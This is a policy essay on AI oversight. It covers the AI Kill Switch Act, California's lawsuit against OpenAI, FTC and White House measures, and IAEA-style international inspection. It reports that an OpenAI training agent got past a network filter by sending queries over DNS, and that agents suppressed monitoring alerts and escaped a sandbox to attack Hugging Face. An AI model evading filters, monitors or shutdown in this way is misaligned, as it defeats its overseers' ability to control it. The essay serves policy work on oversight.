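This is true when *p* is above about 23 per cent. If a dangerous model would instead cause $100 billion in damage, the supervisor should block it whenever *p* is above about 0.3 per cent. Evaluators cannot reliably tell a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster from a 1 per cent chance, so two reasonable officials could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

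The calculation also doesn't account for who is harmed by each kind of mistake. If a supervisor blocks a model by mistake, the developer loses revenue and will complain immediately. Customers lose too, perhaps including patients the model would have helped, but most will never know. If a dangerous model causes an attack, much of the harm falls on people with no connection to the developer. A supervisor that hears mainly from developers will therefore tend to underestimate the danger, while one that fears being blamed for a disaster may block too much.

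One practical guide is how easily officials could reverse the decision. A month's delay is temporary. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have downloaded. Even when withdrawal is possible, it cannot undo the harm already done. A supervisor could therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence before an open release than before a closed one, even for equally capable models.

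The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. A model then stays off the market if the developer must prove it is safe, but can be released if the government must prove it is dangerous. California's experts would put the burden on the government for emergency shutdowns.

The law could also shift the burden of proof to a developer after a specific warning sign, such as a model escaping its sandbox. The developer, normally free to proceed, would then have to show that it had fixed the problem. OpenAI set itself a similar condition after an escape in September. It said it would resume work on its most capable models only after confirming the repair and doing more adversarial testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. This rule would spare officials from having to predict what the model might do next, because they would need to prove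 only that an escape happened.

The law must also specify what happens if the reviewer misses a deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could then release its model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration of a shutdown order, but the request would be denied if officials did not answer within five days, so the government could defeat it by ignoring it. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order, so a company might have to go to court to end it even after the danger had passed. It would be fairer for the order to lapse after a few weeks unless officials renewed it with written reasons.

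### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their models and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order them to use it.

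The bill covers AI systems that needed more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
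- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad. It could arguably cover a chatbot that flatters users when its developer wanted honest answers. But an order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials could hardly justify shutting down a whole model over flattery. They could start by slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

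A company that received an order would have to save the model's weights and records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials could then inspect its premises to check. Saving the weights is sensible, but investigators would also need permission to run the model, and METR did not have that permission after the Hugging Face attack.

The bill has two serious gaps. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers companies only if they offer the technology to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. So Homeland Security might have had no power to stop it. The testing exemption is meant to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely. Congress could keep it for that purpose but end it as soon as a model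 gets out of the test environment.

The reporting deadline is also too long. A company would have 15 days to tell Homeland Security about an incident, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Unless the victim or an employee warned them earlier, officials would usually learn of an incident too late to order an emergency shutdown.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. But the sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the better argument that companies might meet the government's minimum standard and stop there, producing "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also expects officials to misuse the power. The proportionality rule and the right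 to go to court reduce that danger, but an order would take effect before any judge had considered it.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. Senator John Kennedy has proposed a rival bill that would leave shutdown decisions to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Kennedy's approach would avoid political misuse but would not help if a company refused to act.

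### The switch that failed

On 20 September an AI agent in training at OpenAI was working on a difficult search question without internet access. It tried to reach a public chatbot, but a filter blocked the request. The agent then found that DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, still worked, and sent the chatbot questions through it. It first asked a simple question about France, then made 18 requests for help with the task, according to NDTV Profit.

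*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The alert should also have stopped the training run automatically but did not, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

The harm from this escape appears to have been minor, but an agent attacking a hospital could have done a lot of damage in that time. A government order would not have been faster, because officials would first have had to hear about the escape and consult two other departments. Emergency shutdown therefore depends mainly on the company's own equipment and staff. A legal order is more useful when a company knows about a danger and refuses to stop.

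Having a kill switch is also not enough. OpenAI had one, and its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Newsom's September order also requires California officials to check regularly that kill switches work. A supervisor could do this with unannounced drills, in which a company has to stop a real training run while an inspector times it. The drills would use some computing time, but they would probably have found OpenAI's fault before an agent did.

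Drills should include a model that tries to avoid being stopped. In early October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An automatic switch that waits for an alert will not trigger if the agent can suppress that alert, so the switch should run on separate equipment that the model cannot reach.

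### Copies outside the company's control

Even a reliable shutdown switch stops only the copies of a model connected to it. Large models run in data centres around the world designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. To stop a model, an operator may therefore have to shut down many machines in several countries.

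Some customers also run models on their own equipment. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini for customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection. Officials would need the customer's cooperation to shut it down there. A supervisor could require developers to keep a list of every place where a copy runs and to write into each customer's contract a duty to shut the model down.

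Neither measure works for open weights, because the developer cannot reach the copies that people have downloaded. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, raised this problem in April in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). It objected to draft EU rules that would let the Commission order temporary measures against a model's developer, arguing that these could be technically unworkable for open-source models and could disrupt the many products built on a model.

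CCIA Europe is right about models people have already downloaded, but this strengthens the case for reviewing a powerful open model before release. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require such a review. It might not cover the developer of a dangerous open model at all, because a company that gives its weights away may never earn $500 million from them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Congress has not granted any of these powers, so officials have turned to older laws. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He argued that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

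The state makes two claims, neither of them directly under SB 53. It says OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also says OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal category that has traditionally covered things like polluted water and blocked roads. To prove the nuisance claim, the state has to show that the potential harm to the public outweighs the value of the testing. Bonta's complaint is about inadequate safeguards, which is harder for OpenAI to answer than a challenge to all testing of dangerous abilities. OpenAI would have a strong reply to that broader challenge, because developers need those tests to find out what a model can do.

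California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In the complaint, Bonta says the company informed his office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents it was testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total only $400,000.

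But the way the court counts violations could matter more than the $2,500 limit. The count could be much higher if the court treated every misleading statement to a customer as a violation. In an earlier California case about surgical implants, judges counted so many misleading communications that Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

OpenAI told AP that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, which may persuade a judge that new orders are unnecessary but do not show that its earlier testing was lawful. No court has ruled on the claims, and a final decision could take years, though the state might obtain a temporary order before then.

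At least eight other states had sued OpenAI before California did, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to children and adults. Florida has asked for limits on future models. A judge can order a company to stop a practice that has already hurt people, but would struggle to set safe limits for a model that does not exist yet. The court would probably need an outside expert to monitor the company, in effect a small, temporary supervisor for one developer. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court for a broader order that would halt further AI development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. Judges are unlikely to impose such a halt when Congress has considered one and not passed it.

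### The Federal Trade Commission and the White House

The FTC's investigation of how AI companies disclosed and contained incidents could affect the whole industry. The agency can demand documents and testimony. To win a case, it would have to show that a company had misled customers about something that mattered to them, or that its conduct was likely to cause substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

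The FTC's main weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general rules. It has to obtain an order or settlement first, then fine the company for breaking it, as it did with Facebook. For an AI developer, the settlement might matter more than any fine. FTC orders often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments, so the agency could use one to put an auditor inside a frontier company without a new law. But it could require this only of companies that settled or lost a case, not of their competitors.

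The White House has tried to get companies to report incidents without taking them to court. The clearest attempt came in October, when, according to VandeHei and Allen, the Super Intelligence Force warned that notification and repair were "not optional".

A legal basis for such a general demand is hard to find, because neither the White House Accord nor the Force can impose legal duties. SB 53 requires companies to report some incidents, but those reports go to California officials. Since it sold shares in November, Anthropic has been subject to stock market rules that require it to tell investors promptly about a serious cybersecurity incident. Those rules mainly concern threats to the company's own systems and data, so an attack by its model on someone else might not count.

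Victims could try to recover their losses under the federal computer crime law, which lets them sue over unauthorised access. But that law generally covers intentional access, and a developer could argue that no person intended what its model did. A company that ignored the Force could still lose government contracts or attract an investigation, which may be enough to make most companies comply. The Force's review of whether the law should require such reports suggests that no general duty exists yet.

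## Would a national body be enough?

A national supervisor could insist on inspecting offices and data centres only in its own country. The San Francisco court handling California's case faces the same limit. It can order changes at OpenAI, which is based in the city, but could do very little about DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its newest model that month, so anyone in Italy could still download the model and run it without the company's help.

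### What an American supervisor would miss

A US supervisor would have a large advantage, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. The main developers outside its reach would be Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The EU AI Office supervises Europe's best-known developer, Mistral AI in Paris, as well as Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, but it cannot send inspectors into laboratories in China.

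China regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to register many of them and put them through a security assessment. These rules mostly cover the content of a model's answers, especially on politics, and exempt models that a company does not offer to the public.

New dangers will usually appear first in the most capable models, so an American supervisor would be well placed to catch them. That advantage may not last. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If a Chinese developer matched an American model a year later and published the weights, hackers could download the model and gain an ability that the American supervisor had kept off the market.

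Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already complains that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He wants American companies to keep their lead, which he sees as the best defence. A lead could help them build better protection, but attackers would still have access to the Chinese models.

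### How nuclear inspectors work

People who want an international supervisor usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The IAEA does much of its inspection work under a 1968 treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check that they were complying.

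Each country first gives the International Atomic Energy Agency the designs of its nuclear plants and a running account of its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors then check the account against the material by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples. They leave seals and cameras behind to show whether anyone moves anything after they go. They are looking for the loss of enough material to make a bomb, which the Agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium.

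Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency used to see little beyond what a country had declared, and Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its inspected sites. Since 1997 the Agency has offered countries an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, often at a day's notice. About 140 have accepted it.

If a country breaks the rules, the case goes to the Agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can tell the country to correct the violation and report it to the UN Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions. The process can take years. An opposition group exposed a secret Iranian enrichment plant in August 2002, the Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

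### What inspectors could count

Large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose an advanced chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and a developer wants to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in three months (about 7.8 million seconds):

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

With cooling, those chips would use roughly as much electricity as 35,000 American homes. Inspectors could look for power use on that scale. They could also track the chips from the factory, because very few companies can make them. The most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But each of these suppliers is subject to a government with its own interests. The National reports opposition in the Netherlands to Amodei's support for a new measure to limit China's access to chips.

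An AI inspector would need a data centre's records as well as a count of its chips, because the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) contrasts them with aircraft and enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine. A chip's location also does not identify the developer using it, since Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries.

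The biggest difference between AI models and nuclear material is that models can be copied. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a store 8 kilograms short, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An international agency could check who was training large models, but it could never confirm that no other copies of a finished model existed. It would have to do its most important work before a developer published the weights or a thief took them.

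The politics also differ, because the 1968 treaty puts the heaviest inspections on countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China above all. Those two are among the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, which let the Agency inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. As Altman argues, rival powers have governed dangerous technology together before, but Washington and Moscow found it easier to agree on inspections that mostly restricted other countries.

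### From an AI watchdog to a US-led forum

Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an AI version of the IAEA in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, six days after Altman's Senate testimony. They wrote that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. Smaller projects would need no licences or audits. The authority would deal with existential risk and leave each country to decide what an AI system may say.

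The founders wanted companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, and individual countries to follow. They named no member governments and did not explain what would happen if one refused to admit inspectors. They also thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The authority they proposed would need a milder form of global surveillance, because it could enforce a threshold only if it knew who was close to reaching it.

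By May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had said the company would support a global AI governance body that the United States led and China joined, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American reported. The following week Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. An organisation that made a slowdown possible would have much less power than one that could order it, and neither company specified in its statement who would decide when to slow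 down.

Altman was more specific in the Financial Times on 1 July, proposing a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others that would set standards and assess risks. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. The forum could threaten to withhold that access, but the threat would work best on countries without strong models of their own. China has its own developers, and OpenAI already has its own models. The forum would still need American law to control the American companies. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution argued that the G7 group of rich democracies should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable, SiliconANGLE reported.

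On 23 September Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for global regulation of AI, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*. Altman warned that people could lose control to AI, or that a few people could use it to gain too much power over everyone else. The Council has stronger legal powers than any body the two men had proposed, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

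### Burnham's coalition

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The G20's members include the United States, China and the EU. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how companies manage those risks. AI must also benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

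The Compact would not create an inspectorate. According to Respekt's Czech report *Británie má v plánu navrhnout globální pravidla pro regulaci AI*, Burnham's precedent is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which, he said, governments agreed on principles and each applied them in its own way. That response produced stricter bank rules in most large economies, but national control also let governments delay. International regulators finished the last part of the Basel III bank rules in 2017, and Britain put off most of its own version until January 2027. AI developers would have released many generations of models in that time.

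Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before this month's G20 meeting in Miami, and he has offered its expertise to other countries, which could help governments without testers of their own. But Britain is seeking international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham is therefore asking other countries to support independent checks that Britain has not made compulsory.

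Burnham also declined to join the initiative of more than 20 countries, led by Norway and Finland, which raised the possibility of a UN regulator. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said Britain should have signed and suggested that it held back partly to protect its institute's special access to American models, as Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If so, that access constrains Britain, because its testers depend on the goodwill of the American government, which opposes the rules Burnham wants.

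Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes American reservations and Chinese ambitions as obstacles to the plan. Britain could go ahead with a "coalition of the willing", but without the United States and China the coalition would have few frontier developers to supervise.

### What Washington and Beijing will accept

Trump told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing risks little by supporting the UN's role while Washington blocks a UN regulator, and that support does not commit it to admitting foreign inspectors.

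The two governments are more willing to talk to each other. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the talks, and the governments set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

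Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent has said the United States and China also expect to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists other possible topics, including agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Discussing these topics would not let either government compel the other to do anything.

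The incident channel could still be valuable. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it might cover an agent that broke into computers in the other country. Both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. An international arrangement would therefore need national supervisors first, because a government cannot warn another about an incident it does not know about.

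Nuclear power offers a precedent here too. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed a convention requiring prompt notice of accidents that could affect other countries. They did this during the Cold War, without solving the much harder problem of inspecting each other's weapons.

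According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the meeting included the agreement, so outsiders cannot check its terms. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chip controls might one day help inspectors, but for now they are a source of conflict between the countries that would have to admit the inspectors.

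### Would developers move abroad?

Moving abroad to avoid national rules would be harder for a frontier AI company than for companies in some other industries, which weakens the common argument that such rules only push development to another country. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX moved its headquarters in 2021 from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, where the rules were friendlier. A frontier AI company would need to find tens of thousands of chips, a huge supply of electricity and a government willing to host it, and persuade its researchers to come. It would also gain little by moving if the law applied to every model sold in the United States, wherever the developer had trained it.

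The threat of losing access to a large market can even persuade a country to admit inspectors it has refused. For over a decade China blocked the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the Board said it had full access. The threat worked because the companies valued American investors. A Chinese AI developer with few American customers would have less to lose, and the Chinese government would probably guard a frontier laboratory more closely than audit records.

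Companies sometimes give up a market instead of adapting to its rules. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer EU users a model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. But it did not move its research, and Europeans went without one product. A smaller market such as Britain faces a serious risk that companies will withhold products rather than adapt to its rules.

Opponents of national rules have a better argument about competition in other countries. If an American supervisor delayed a model for two months, a Chinese rival could use the time to win customers in Brazil or India, where American law would not restrict it. Burnham's coalition could help here, even without the United States and China. If Brazil, India, Britain and the EU all required the same tests, Chinese and American developers would both have to pass them to sell their models there.

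Such rules would cover only what a company sold. Inspectors could examine a model that a developer kept for its own research only if the government of the country where its computers were located consented.
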